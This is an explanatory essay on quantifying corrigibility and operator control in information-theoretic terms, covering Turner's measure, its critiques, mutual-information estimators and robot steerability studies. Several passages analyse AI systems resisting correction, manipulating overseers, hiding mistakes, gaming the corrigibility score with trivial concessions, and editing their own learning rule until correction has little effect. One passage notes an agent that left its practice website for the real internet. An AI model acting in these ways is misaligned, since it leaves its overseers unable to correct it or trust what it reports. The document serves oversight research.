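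Between full access and none lies the case where the AI interferes some of the time. The following calculation is an addition to Turner's example. Let the human have two options, to keep the AI's current policy or to install one other, and let the AI's manipulation block the change half the time. "Keep" always works and "change" works half the time. Information theorists call this a Z-channel, one in which only one of the two inputs can go wrong. If the human chooses "change" with probability $q$, the policy actually changes with probability $q/2$, and the mutual information is

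$$I = h(q/2) - q.$$

The second term is $q$ because a choice of "change" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the AI's later policy, and a choice of "keep" leaves none. The largest value is $h(0.2) - 0.4 = \log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32$ bits, at $q = 0.4$. Blocking half of the changes therefore removes about two thirds of the human's original bit.

In this case, a human who wants each option half the time gets the desired result 75% of the time. The robot that matched its instructions 75% of the time carried only 0.19 bits, because both of its turns were unreliable. Here, the policy changes only when the human asks, so only an unchanged policy is ambiguous.

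The figure of 0.32 bits also assumes a single attempt. If the human can try again on later turns, and each attempt has an independent one-in-two chance, the score rises:

| Attempts before time $n$ | Chance that every attempt fails | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.99 |

An AI that resists correction half the time therefore scores almost as well as one that never resists, if $n$ is late enough. Whether the delay matters depends on what the AI does before it is corrected, which the score does not measure.

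### Persuasion and manipulation

In the room, persuasion overrides the human's attempt to choose a colour, but not a determined choice or a new policy typed into the terminal, so it does not change the score. Turner reasons that people presumably have policies that ignore persuasion "if they put their mind to it", and the maximum in the formula takes those policies into account. Manipulation works regardless of the human's policy. This is a rule of the room, but in real settings, Turner says, it would happen because the AI exploits the way people make decisions, for example with biased information or emotional pressure.

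He separates honest persuasion from manipulation by how a person's choice depends on what the person wants. After honest persuasion, someone who likes red shoes buys red shoes and someone who likes blue shoes buys blue ones. If people buy red shoes whatever their goals, something has manipulated them. Manipulation makes people less able to achieve a wide range of goals, while honest persuasion introduces true considerations without filtering them and does not reduce that ability.

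That second criterion is needed because the shoe test alone would count some truthful warnings as manipulation. If a shop assistant truthfully says that the blue shoes are soaked in acid, everyone will buy red, but nobody has been manipulated. The warning leaves people better able to get what they want, so it isn't manipulation under Turner's fuller criterion. The formula lacks this criterion. It measures only whether different human policies still lead to different AI policies, and there are several ways this can differ from whether the human was manipulated.

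Turner himself raises the problem that an AI might manipulate different people into changing its policy in different ways. It could frighten cautious people into installing one program and flatter vain people into installing another. Neither group gets what it wanted, but the result still depends on the human, so there is still some mutual information. He also describes an AI that persuades people to change only what it would do in circumstances that will never arise. Such an AI can have the maximum score. Turner says the problem disappears if the human can install every possible policy, because steering people towards a few of them would then lower the score.

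*Corrigibility Transformation* warns that an agent may hide information that would lead people to try to update its goal. An AI that hid its mistakes but left the terminal on would keep its full score in Turner's game, because the human could still install any of the policies, despite having no reason to do so.

A reader commenting on *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* objects that writing manipulation into the rules of the game requires defining it. That is easy in a toy example, but in the real world "anything that you forget to define as manipulation is fully up for grabs". Another reader criticises treating a policy as either cognitively accessible or not. Some manipulation makes a policy harder to think of or more costly to carry out without making it impossible, so the reader suggests weighting each policy by the expected cost of finding and switching to it. This would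 also cover people who could ignore persuasion in principle but rarely do.

### What the score leaves out

Turner acknowledges that his measure ignores what the human loses by correcting the AI. In an extreme case, an AI that kills the human immediately before adopting the policy the human asked for has a high score, because the human changed its policy. An AI that kills the human before the request gets through has a score of 0. He also notes that a high score does not require obedience, as with the robot that always does the reverse of what it is told.

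The most detailed criticism came from the commenter tailcalled and is collected in *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. Part of it concerns which policies count as accessible. In one example, a human is locked in a box with a password-protected computer that gives complete control over the AI. Typing the password is physically easy, so the human could take control, and the AI counts as highly corrigible even if the human doesn't know the password. The set of accessible policies should presumably exclude typing the password in that case, but tailcalled thinks it would be difficult to say in general what to exclude.

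The rest of the criticism concerns an AI that tries to keep its own score high. Such an AI has a reason to offer trivial changes first, because after a far-reaching change it might no longer look for ways to let people alter it. For example, suppose that five of the robot's ten situations never arise, and that the terminal accepts changes only to the entries for those five. The operator can choose among $2^5 = 32$ policies, so the score is 5 bits, but the robot behaves exactly as before. A terminal that offered only a choice between braking and not braking at the top of the stairs would score 1 bit. An AI could also keep its score high by making its cooperation depend on human behaviour that will never occur, because the maximum includes policies nobody would adopt. In tailcalled's example, the AI promises to do whatever people ask, as long as they enter its "eternal torture chamber".

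Turner replied that these points were good but that he had been describing a quantity that captures one "shard" of the concept, not proposing a way to build corrigible AI. He added a note to the post in December 2021 to make this clear. In his conclusion, he calls the measure hard to apply in practice and "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against". This is a fair answer to the objections about incentives, but someone who only wanted to measure an existing robot, not train it, would still get 5 bits for the useless terminal and still have to decide what to do about the password.

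Another commenter objected that the measure ignores whether policies are good or bad. Suppose that $10^{30}$ of an AI's possible policies are good and $10^{50}$ are bad. Complete freedom to choose among the good ones counts as about 100 bits, and the same freedom among the bad ones counts as about 166. If the human can already install any of the bad policies, the ability to install any of the good ones too adds less than a billionth of a billionth of a bit. The commenter would give more weight to changes that people might want, and prefers another of Turner's ideas, "non-obstruction", which concerns whether an AI makes people less able to achieve their goals.

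Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines the upper extreme, "perfect corrigibility", as a supervisor's ability to change the agent's policy to any other policy. For the robot with ten situations, that would mean all 10 bits. The thesis calls this definition optimistic because no real supervisor could install the best policy for every possible goal. Even perfect corrigibility affects only the future, so the thesis's limit on worst-case loss applies when the agent is certain to be able to return to its starting state within a set number of steps. A robot that has smashed a vase may be just as easy to reprogram as one that hasn't, but its owner can no longer get the vase back.

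Some of these problems come from using the policy as the output, because a policy is far removed from its effects, as tailcalled observes. tailcalled's *Stop button* had proposed looking at effects directly, by comparing what would happen if a human tried to press an AI's stop button with what would happen if nobody did. The AI would be rewarded for making the outcome depend on what people want. Because each comparison fixes the human's behaviour in advance, the AI gains nothing by manipulating that behaviour.

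A follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, explains why this becomes difficult for anything richer than one bit. Suppose an AI plans the food for a meeting. In training, people state preferences that were fixed beforehand, and the AI learns to treat their statements as evidence of what to bring. At a real meeting, people object just after the AI suggests something. One objection could also have followed a suggestion by coincidence in training, but the probability of a long run of such coincidences falls exponentially with its length. Training therefore hardly affects how the AI behaves after such a run, and the AI may conclude that people are merely reacting to it and stop treating their objections as evidence. The post argues that a stop button can avoid the problem because the AI shuts down at the first sign that somebody wants it to.

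### Corrective leverage in systems that learn

In Turner's game, $f$ is a fixed feature of the environment. In a system that learns, the part that turns corrections into new policies belongs to the agent, and it may change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that can modify how it learns and that responds both to reward for its task and to human correction. Over time it edits its own update rule until correction has almost no weight. It keeps improving at its task and still appears to process every correction, but the corrections no longer have much effect.

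Wang and colleagues use "corrective leverage" to mean the degree to which a limited corrective intervention produces a change that generalises, rather than a local patch or no real change. They define it in words, without a formula. They propose a range of proxies for it, such as applying a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how far the system's outputs move, or checking whether the system can unlearn a behaviour within a set number of examples. They do not equate the common target of these proxies with any particular estimator.

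Wang and colleagues also ran a small experiment on an artificial classification task. One model stopped training at a fixed budget, and another continued to more than twice that budget. The two models reached almost identical accuracy, 0.917 and 0.915. The researchers then gave each model the same correction and tested it on similar cases not included in the correction. The model that had stopped early gained 0.0050 in accuracy, and the one that had continued gained 0.0044, about 12% less. Relative to how far the correction had moved each model's parameters, the gain was 23% smaller for the model that had continued.

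This is weak evidence because the difference between the two gains is 0.0006, and the reported spread around each gain is more than five times as large. Wang and colleagues call the differences modest and present the study as an illustration of the mechanism. Neither model edited its own learning rule, so the experiment also does not show whether self-modifying agents would tend to do so.

The gain in accuracy is not measured in bits, and testing a single fixed correction could not give a measurement in bits. To measure a capacity, an experimenter would have to give different corrections to copies of the same system and test how well each copy's correction can be identified from its resulting policy. A system that improved equally after every correction, whatever its content, would show a gain in accuracy but have a capacity of 0.

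Corrective leverage requires a change to generalise, which Turner's score does not. Suppose someone corrects a robot by showing it one staircase at which it should have braked. If the robot can represent all 1,024 policies, it can change its behaviour at that staircase and nowhere else. If it can represent only two policies, braking at every drop or at none, the same example changes its behaviour everywhere. Turner's measure allows up to 10 bits for the first robot and only 1 for the second, but the first robot's owner may need ten examples to use all 10 bits. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies the general problem of when a self-modifying agent remains able to learn from limited data and when it moves to a family of models too large for the data available. Wang and colleagues apply the same concern to human feedback, which a sufficiently flexible system could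 satisfy as a special case without changing its broader policy.

One proposal for protecting corrective leverage is to have a system reject any edit to itself that would reduce the leverage below a set threshold. This works only if the agent can't rewrite the check, so the proposal is to place the check outside the agent, for example in hardware or in an external approval system. That would restore an assumption of Turner's game, in which neither player controls the rule that updates policies.

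*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) provides formulas based on channel capacity for systems that learn from people, but they apply to an earlier stage, in which people's values pass into their judgments and then into the feedback they give, with some loss at each step. The capacity of this channel sets a lower bound on the trained system's error and also appears in an upper bound. Collecting more feedback does not remove the lower bound if the capacity stays fixed and the values are no easier to tell apart. Once the useful part of the feedback has used up the capacity, further training can still reduce the measured error by fitting quirks of the feedback. The paper connects this with reports of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. Such a system could be completely open to correction and still learn the wrong policy, because the feedback did not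 contain enough information to specify the right one.

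## How are these quantities computed or estimated?

For a robot with two instructions and two possible turns, you can calculate the capacity with one line of algebra. Most machines need an algorithm, and the right one depends on what the tester knows. A tester who knows the probability of each outcome given each input can compute the capacity exactly. With only a record of inputs and outcomes, the tester has to estimate it, and for high-capacity channels there is a proven limit on what such an estimate can guarantee.

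### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published the exact method in 1972. It searches for the input probabilities that give the largest mutual information. In the version that Salge and colleagues set out for empowerment, one starts with any probabilities, usually equal ones, and computes a score for each input $a_v$:

$$d_v = \sum_s p(s \mid a_v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a_v)}{p(s)}.$$

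$p(s)$ is the overall probability of outcome $s$ under the current input probabilities. The score $d_v$ measures, in bits, how much the outcomes of input $v$ differ from outcomes in general, and the average score over all inputs is the mutual information. One then multiplies each input's probability by $2^{d_v}$, rescales the results to add up to 1, and repeats. Inputs with distinctive outcomes become more probable with each round.

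The Z-channel from the discussion of Turner's measure makes a good test. The human either keeps the AI's policy, which always works, or tries to change it, which works half the time. If both choices are equally likely, the policy stays the same 75% of the time. The score for "keep" is then $\log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$. The score for "change" is $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.25) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.75) = 0.208$. The average is 0.311 bits. Multiplying the two probabilities by $2^{0.415}$ and $2^{0.208}$ gives 0.667 and 0.577, which rescale to 53.6% and 46.4%. Further rounds continue in the same direction:

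| Round | Share of "change" | Score of "keep" | Score of "change" | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 42.6% | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.323 | 0.321 | 0.322 |

The scores converge to 0.322 bits as the share of "change" approaches 40%, matching the earlier formula. The capacity always lies between the average and highest scores, so the calculation can stop once those two are close enough. After ten rounds, the table gives the capacity to within about a thousandth of a bit.

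Here the search hardly matters, because equal use of the two options already gives 97% of the capacity. It matters a great deal when many inputs do the same thing. Suppose a robot responds to a hundred instructions, but ninety-nine make it go and one makes it stop. Using all hundred equally often gives the operator 0.08 bits, while the capacity is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues warn that an input that starts with a probability of 0 stays there, so the algorithm's result can never reflect the value of an instruction that the tester left out.

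### Why long sequences are so expensive

Empowerment over several steps treats each sequence of actions as one input. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, almost 10 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the running time of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as on the order of $N^K S^2$, for $N$ actions, $K$ steps and $S$ states. A small maze with 400 positions therefore needs about half a billion operations for five steps and 1.6 trillion for ten. The number of states can also be very large. If the outcome is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are $2^{400}$ possibilities, too many for any computer to list.

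Allowing the operator to look between steps increases the number of inputs further, because each input is then a plan that specifies a response to every possible observation. With five actions and five possible observations after the first action, there are 25 fixed two-step sequences but 15,625 plans. Turner's measure has the same difficulty, since its inputs are whole human policies. A person with two options in each of twenty situations has about a million possible policies.

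Salge and colleagues describe "impoverished empowerment", a shortcut by Anthony and colleagues. It computes empowerment over a few steps, keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most, and extends those from where they end. A little noise in the model improves the selection. Without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells contribute as much as two that end at opposite sides of a room, but noise makes the neighbouring outcomes overlap, so the pair that is further apart contributes more.

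Sampling outcomes instead of listing them also helps, but Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, judged the sampled version of Blahut–Arimoto too slow to run live on a robot. They replaced the sampling with formulas for Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and tested the result on a simulated pendulum, where empowerment was highest in the upright position, as with earlier methods.

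### Continuous controls and water-filling

A joystick has a continuum of positions, so if neither the joystick nor the robot's sensor had any noise, one push could carry infinitely many digits and the capacity would be infinite. Real machines always have some noise, but a simulation may have none, so the modeller has to add it.

The crudest way to handle continuous positions is to sort them into bins and run the discrete algorithm. Salge and colleagues show how this can mislead. In their example, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the tester rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent then appears able to reach two places from 1.5 (1 and 2) but only one from 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere. Kernel density estimates, which smooth samples into a continuous distribution, avoid these bin edges and are an option for robot policies.

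A faster approach assumes that the outcome responds in proportion to the controls and that the noise is Gaussian. A standard matrix decomposition then splits the link into separate channels that don't interfere with each other. Each has a gain $g_i$, which measures how strongly a push along that channel shows up against the noise. The capacity is

$$C = \max_{P_1, P_2, \dots}\; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + g_i P_i), \qquad \sum_i P_i \le P,$$

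where $P$ is a limit on the average squared size of the control signal, called the power by analogy with radio. The remaining question is how to divide the power among the channels, and the answer is called water-filling. Picture a tank with an uneven floor, whose height under each channel is $1/g_i$, and pour in the power like water. With gains of 4 and 1, the floor heights are 0.25 and 1. The first 0.75 units of power all go to the stronger channel. After that the levels are equal and the two channels share any further power evenly.

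Shah and colleagues use this method for machines whose response is not proportional to their input. They predict what the machine would do without any control, calculate how far a small nudge at each step would shift the final state, add sensor noise, and apply water-filling to the result. With several agents, each takes a turn recalculating the best way to divide its power, treating the other agents' power as noise, until none of the divisions change. The computation in each round grows with the square of the number of agents, which is slow enough growth that they could simulate a flock of 125.

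The power limit can change which of two situations gives more control. Compare a corridor, where a robot responds strongly to forward and backward pushes (gain 4) and cannot move sideways, with an open room where it responds moderately in both directions (gain 2 each):

| Power | Corridor (bits) | Open room (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 2.32 |

The best location shifts from the corridor to the room as the signal gets stronger. Salge and colleagues found the same kind of shift with a pendulum. At low power, the upright position had the highest empowerment, and an empowerment-seeking controller swung the pendulum up. At higher power, with some settings, the controller left it hanging. They limited average power because this makes the mathematics manageable, but they doubt that such a limit suits robots, whose motors have hard maximum and minimum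 settings.

The assumption of small nudges is the more serious weakness when measuring an operator's control. A robot might ignore light pressure on a joystick but still halt when someone presses the stop button. A calculation based on light pressure would give a capacity of 0 bits for the operator's control of that robot.

### Guessing the instruction from the behaviour

When nobody can write down the channel's probabilities, a tester can still collect examples and train a program, called a decoder, to guess the instruction from the behaviour. David Barber and Felix Agakov showed in 2003 how to turn the quality of its guesses into a lower bound on mutual information:

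$$I(U;A) \;\ge\; H(U) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(U \mid A)\big].$$

Here $q(U \mid A)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the true instruction after seeing the behaviour, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all examples. The inequality holds for every decoder because the gap between its two sides is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the correct ones and can't be negative.

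When the robot obeys 90% of the time and both instructions are equally common, a decoder that assigns 90% probability to the robot having obeyed is correct, and the bound equals the true value of 0.53 bits. A decoder that assigns 99% makes the same guesses, but its bound is only 0.32 bits because it gives the true instruction a probability of just 1% in the one case in ten when the robot disobeys. A decoder that assigns 75% gives a bound of 0.43 bits. The bound can be negative, as it is for a decoder that swaps left and right.

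Mohamed and Rezende used neural networks for both the decoder and the distribution of action sequences, and trained them alternately. The decoder learns to recover past action sequences from the states where they began and ended. The distribution then shifts towards the sequences that the decoder recovers well, and the decoder trains again on the new mix. The method needs only samples of what happened, and the computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps. On mazes with at most 400 states, where exact values were available, the estimates from pixel images peaked in the same places as the exact values. For one maze with two rooms, the correlation with the exact values was 1.00 and the $R^2$ was 0.90, which suggests that the estimates ranked the states correctly but were somewhat off in absolute value. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020)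 points out that an agent that seeks empowerment must also learn how to act on the estimates, so it has to learn three distributions at once.

The inequality contains the entropy of the input, $H(U)$, which is often unknown. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) note in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the bound becomes a practical estimate when this entropy is known. A tester who draws an operator's instructions at random from a list knows their entropy exactly, and so can use the bound to estimate the operator's control.

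A lower bound can show that an operator has at least a certain amount of influence, but it can't show that a stranger has little, because a low figure may only mean that the decoder is poor. Showing that a stranger has little influence requires an upper bound, and Poole and colleagues give one for cases where the probability of each output given each input is known. These cases include a language model whose internals are open to the tester, who can then calculate the probability of any reply to any prompt. With a fixed list of prompts, the tester can sample replies and compare each reply's probability under its own prompt with its average probability under all of them, without using a decoder. But the result counts every difference in wording, and no formula gives the probabilities of what happens after the model sends an email or edits a file.

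### Contrastive estimators and their ceiling

Contrastive estimators replace guessing with matching. The tester collects $K$ pairs of instruction and behaviour, shuffles them, and trains a network, called a critic, to score how well any instruction fits any behaviour. The most widely used version, InfoNCE, computes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log_2 \frac{e^{f(u_i,a_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(u_i,a_j)}}\right],$$

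where $f$ is the critic's score. The numerator is the score of the true pair, and the denominator is the average score over all $K$ candidates. Poole and colleagues gave the first full proof that this is a lower bound on mutual information.

The estimate also can't exceed $\log_2 K$, where $K$ is the number of pairs. Even a perfect critic, which gives the true partner an enormous score and everything else almost nothing, makes the numerator only $K$ times as large as the average. With 64 pairs the estimate stops at 6 bits, even if the channel carries far more, and measuring a 20-bit channel takes more than a million pairs. According to Poole and colleagues, small batches are enough to train the critic, but the final measurement still needs a large batch.

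Other estimators have no such ceiling, but their results vary greatly from one sample to the next when the mutual information is large. Poole and colleagues built a family of adjustable bounds in which raising the ceiling increases the variance. They also showed that MINE, a popular neural estimator, gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) proposes a corrected form of InfoNCE and shows that, as the number of comparisons grows, it can behave like anything between two of the older bounds that have no ceiling.

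### What a finite sample can certify

Better estimators can reduce these faults, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to all of them. Consider any procedure that turns $N$ recorded pairs into a number, and suppose that, whatever the true probabilities, the number has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding the true mutual information. If $N$ is at least 50, the number has at least a 96% chance of being no greater than

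$$2\ln N + 5.$$

This limit is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. We can therefore certify at most 27 bits from a thousand pairs and 47 bits from a million. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion pairs.

The reason is a version of the birthday problem. Suppose that a log contains 1,000 instructions, all different, and that the agent carried out every one. The instructions may have come from an enormous pool, in which case the mutual information could be hundreds of bits. But 1,000 random draws from a pool of only 50 million would also contain no repeats 99% of the time, and a pool of that size limits the mutual information to less than 26 bits. Since the log would look the same in both cases, a procedure that must never overstate the mutual information has to allow for the smaller pool. The smallest pool that usually avoids repeats grows with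 the square of $N$, which is why the formula contains a 2.

This limit applies to bounds that must hold whatever the true probabilities are, which McAllester and Stratos call distribution-free. They say that stronger assumptions may allow larger bounds. A tester who chooses the instructions can make a very strong assumption, because the tester knows the size of the pool. For example, suppose that each instruction sets forty switches, with every setting decided by a coin toss, and that a robot sets all forty correctly in each of 1,000 independent trials. The tester can be 99% confident that the robot's failure rate is below 0.46%. Even if every failure were as uninformative as possible, the mutual information would be at least 39.7 bits, well above the theorem's limit of 27 bits for a log of the same length. Strong control is therefore much easier to certify by experiment than from records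 of ordinary use.

Small channels are even easier to estimate. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives guaranteed intervals when the numbers of inputs and outcomes are both finite and known. The sample size needed grows roughly with the product of those two numbers. For one robot and two instructions, it is enough to count how often the robot obeys each one. If it obeys 900 times out of 1,000 and errs equally often on both instructions, a 99% interval for its capacity runs from about 0.46 to 0.61 bits.

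McAllester and Stratos also suggest estimating the two entropies in $H(A) - H(A \mid U)$ separately and subtracting the second from the first. In their experiments with artificial data, this estimator did better than the lower bounds when the mutual information was large, but it guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound, so a given result could be too high or too low.

### Estimators for language-model agents

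Naive counting is useless for text because an agent rarely writes the same thing twice. If every reply in a log is unique, each one occurs with only one instruction, so the replies appear to identify the instructions perfectly, even if the agent never read them.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes an estimator called EELMA. It converts observations and actions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and then trains two contrastive critics. One scores how well a later observation fits the present observation and the agent's action, and the other scores how well it fits the present observation alone. The difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action provides about what happens later.

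On text versions of a grid maze and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where exact calculation was possible, EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When Song and colleagues then had a language model reword the observations, the typical error in the maze was 0.30 bits for plain counting and 0.05 bits for EELMA. But EELMA subtracts one lower bound from another, so its result is neither a lower nor an upper bound and can be negative, unlike true mutual information. On a shopping website, the average estimate was −0.094 bits when an agent typed invalid usernames and passwords and 0.268 bits when it typed valid ones.

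Song and colleagues also report cases in which the estimate was high even though the model performed poorly. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, smaller models generated many different invalid commands. Each command produced its own error message, so these models' actions had many identifiable results and they scored higher than a larger model. In another test, the model Qwen2.5 left the practice website for the real internet in 40% of its attempts, which raised its score while it failed its tasks.

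EELMA measures how much an agent influences its surroundings when it behaves as it usually does, without maximizing over possible actions. To measure an operator's influence instead, a researcher would replace the agent's action with the operator's instruction, and the later observation with the agent's behaviour. This is mathematically possible, but the researcher would have to repeat the checks against exact values for the new channel.

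### Logs and experiments

All these methods start from the probabilities of outcomes given inputs, and they give the same result wherever those probabilities came from. Suppose that a robot shows its next turn on an indicator lamp and ignores everything it hears. Its operator watches the lamp and always requests the turn it shows. The log contains 1 bit of mutual information per turn, although the operator has no control. A larger log would make this figure more precise without correcting it. Directed information fails here for the same reason as at the traffic light.

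To vary the instructions independently of the robot's plans, the tester can wait until the robot has chosen a turn, then toss a coin to decide which instruction to give. Half of the instructions will contradict the lamp. A robot that ignores the operator now scores 0, and one that obeys still scores 1. The tester need only replace a small random share of an operator's ordinary requests and calculate the figure from those, provided that the agent can't tell them from the rest and that a wrong turn does no harm.

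Language-model agents bring a subtler version of the problem. Song and colleagues gave their agents varied goals to elicit varied behaviour. An agent's goal affects both its present action and everything it does afterwards, so the present action can predict a later state without having caused it. For example, an agent that starts each task by writing a note about its goal will seem to have influenced later states by writing it. Replacing some of the agent's actions at random would reveal this error, but comparing EELMA with exact calculations on the same records would not, because the exact calculations would also count the note as influence.

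### Choices that change the figure

Even a perfectly run experiment yields a number that depends on the tester's definitions. Suppose that an operator sets a robot's compass heading with a dial, and that the robot ends up facing within 5 degrees of the setting, with every error in that range equally likely. Thirty-six headings are then far enough apart to be told from each other without fail, so the capacity is $\log_2 36 = 5.17$ bits. Other reasonable descriptions of the same robot give quite different results:

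| What the tester counts | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|
| One setting of the dial, exact heading recorded | 5.17 |
| Record shows only whether the robot faces east or west | 1 |
| Operator may order only the four compass points | 2 |
| Two settings in a row, both headings recorded | 10.34 |
| Two settings in a row, only the last heading recorded | 5.17 |
| Error assumed to be 2.5 degrees instead of 5 | 6.17 |

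A published figure therefore means little without its horizon, the resolution of its outcomes, the set of inputs and the noise model, including any limit on power. It should also come with the input probabilities and a note on whether it is exact, a bound or an estimate that could be too high or too low.

A longer time horizon or a more detailed sensor can hide the differences in empowerment between positions. In a 100-cell maze that Salge and colleagues discuss, empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits and is highest in well-connected places. Over 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell from any other, so every position scores 6.64 bits. If the sensor also recorded every action taken, each action sequence would count as a separate outcome, and all positions would again score the same, however little the actions changed in the maze.

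## Do the measures predict whether robots and interfaces respond to a user?

Someone who sends a robot to fetch an apple may decide halfway that they want an orange. A measure in bits is useful to that person only if robots that score higher are more likely to switch to the orange. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robot arms that follow written instructions. Earlier, *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) tested whether people do better with computer interfaces that score higher on a similar measure.

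### Changing a robot's task halfway

The robots in *ReSteer* run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A robot that can both close an oven and put a bowl in the sink may still close the oven if it is told to move the bowl while its arm is on the way to the oven. Chen and colleagues call a robot steerable if it can switch to a new instruction at any point in its work.

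They measured steerability in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated scene with ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on the stove. The robot began one task, and at a chosen moment the instruction changed to one of the other nine. The trial was a success if the robot completed the new task. Ten trials for every combination of old task, new task and moment add up to about 18,000. The steerability score is the average success rate:

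| Model | Steerability score |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.252 |
| MolmoACT | 0.295 |
| π0.5 | 0.403 |

All three models succeeded more than 90% of the time when the instruction stayed the same. In *DeRail* (2026), a follow-up by another group, π0.5 did worse the later the instruction changed. It completed the new task in 90% of trials when the change came after 10 steps, 52% after 20 and 34% after 25. The researchers discarded any movements still queued from the old instruction, so leftover commands don't explain the failures.

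For their theory, Chen and colleagues use a related quantity, the steerability coverage ratio. Let $\mathcal{S}_i$ be the set of states from which the robot, when told to do task $i$, succeeds with at least some chosen probability. A state is steerable between tasks $i$ and $j$ if the robot can switch successfully in either direction there. The ratio is

$$\mathrm{SCR}_{i\leftrightarrow j} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}^{\text{steer}}_{i\leftrightarrow j}|}{|\mathcal{S}_i \cup \mathcal{S}_j|}.$$

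For example, suppose the robot can do one task from 60 states and the other from 50, including 20 from which it can do both. That makes 90 distinct states, so if all 20 shared states are steerable, the ratio is 20/90, or about 0.22.

The formulas make every shared state steerable, because they define the chance of success after a switch as the chance of success from that state under the new instruction, which is also how they define $\mathcal{S}_j$. The ratio therefore measures only how much the two sets overlap. Chen and colleagues write that there are often fewer steerable states than shared ones, and that switching may work in one direction but not the other, but neither is possible under their formulas. So a low ratio doesn't show whether a robot ignored the new instruction or responded to it but lacked the skill to carry it out from an unfamiliar position. The steerability score has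 the same ambiguity.

### Estimating the information at a single state

Because 18,000 trials take a lot of resources, Chen and colleagues looked for a substitute that doesn't require running the robot. They chose $I(A;L \mid S=s)$, the mutual information between the instruction $L$ and the action $A$ in a given state. It measures how much knowing the instruction reduces the action's entropy.

To estimate it, they hold the state fixed and sample 32 possible actions from the model under each instruction. This is the kind of experiment needed to address the traffic light problem, because it tries every instruction in the same situation. With ten equally likely instructions, the result can be at most $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits.

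Movements are continuous, so the entropies require a probability density. Chen and colleagues use a kernel density estimator, which places a small bell curve on each sampled movement and averages the curves, so the density is high where samples cluster. The estimated entropy is the average negative logarithm of the density at the sampled points. They calculate the entropy for each instruction and for all the samples pooled, and then subtract. The model plans a short sequence of movements at a time. Estimates based on the whole sequence were less stable, so they use only the difference between the last planned action and the robot's current state.

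The width of the bell curves affects the estimate. Suppose one instruction always sends the hand to one point and another always sends it to a point 20 cm away. The true mutual information is 1 bit. Bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 cm give 1.00 bits, but 10 cm gives 0.82 and 20 cm gives 0.32, because wider curves overlap more.

The paper also has an inconsistency in its appendix, which multiplies each logarithm by the density before averaging over the samples. Likely movements already appear more often among the samples, so this counts their probability twice, and the result is not an entropy. Such estimates might still rank states usefully, but they would not be in bits.

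### How strong is the evidence for a correlation?

Chen and colleagues compared the information with the steerability score across models and training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The correlation was 0.74 overall, which means that a straight-line prediction from the information would account for about 55% of the variation in steerability. Among versions of π0.5, the correlation was above 0.9.

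The evidence comes from very few independent models. The steerability comparison covers three publicly available models, and many of the points in the correlation are variants of one of them. Even with ten unrelated models, a correlation of 0.74 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.93. The correlation is higher within the π0.5 family, but training a model to switch tasks could raise both quantities together. This higher correlation supports using the measure to track one model's progress, but it is weaker evidence of how well the measure would predict the behaviour of an unfamiliar robot. The evaluation also took place in a single test scene, according to the project's web page, *Quantifying and Refining the Steerability of Multitask Robot Policies*.

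### What low and high information establish

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that a state with too little information can't be steerable. For two equally likely instructions, the information at a state equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of actions. This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they never overlap. The proof compares it with the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of actions. By Pinsker's inequality,

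$$I(A;L \mid S=s) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}^2,$$

with the information in nats. The robot that obeys 75% of the time turns left with probability 0.75 under one instruction and 0.25 under the other, so its $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0.5. The inequality gives at least 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits, slightly below the true value of 0.19.

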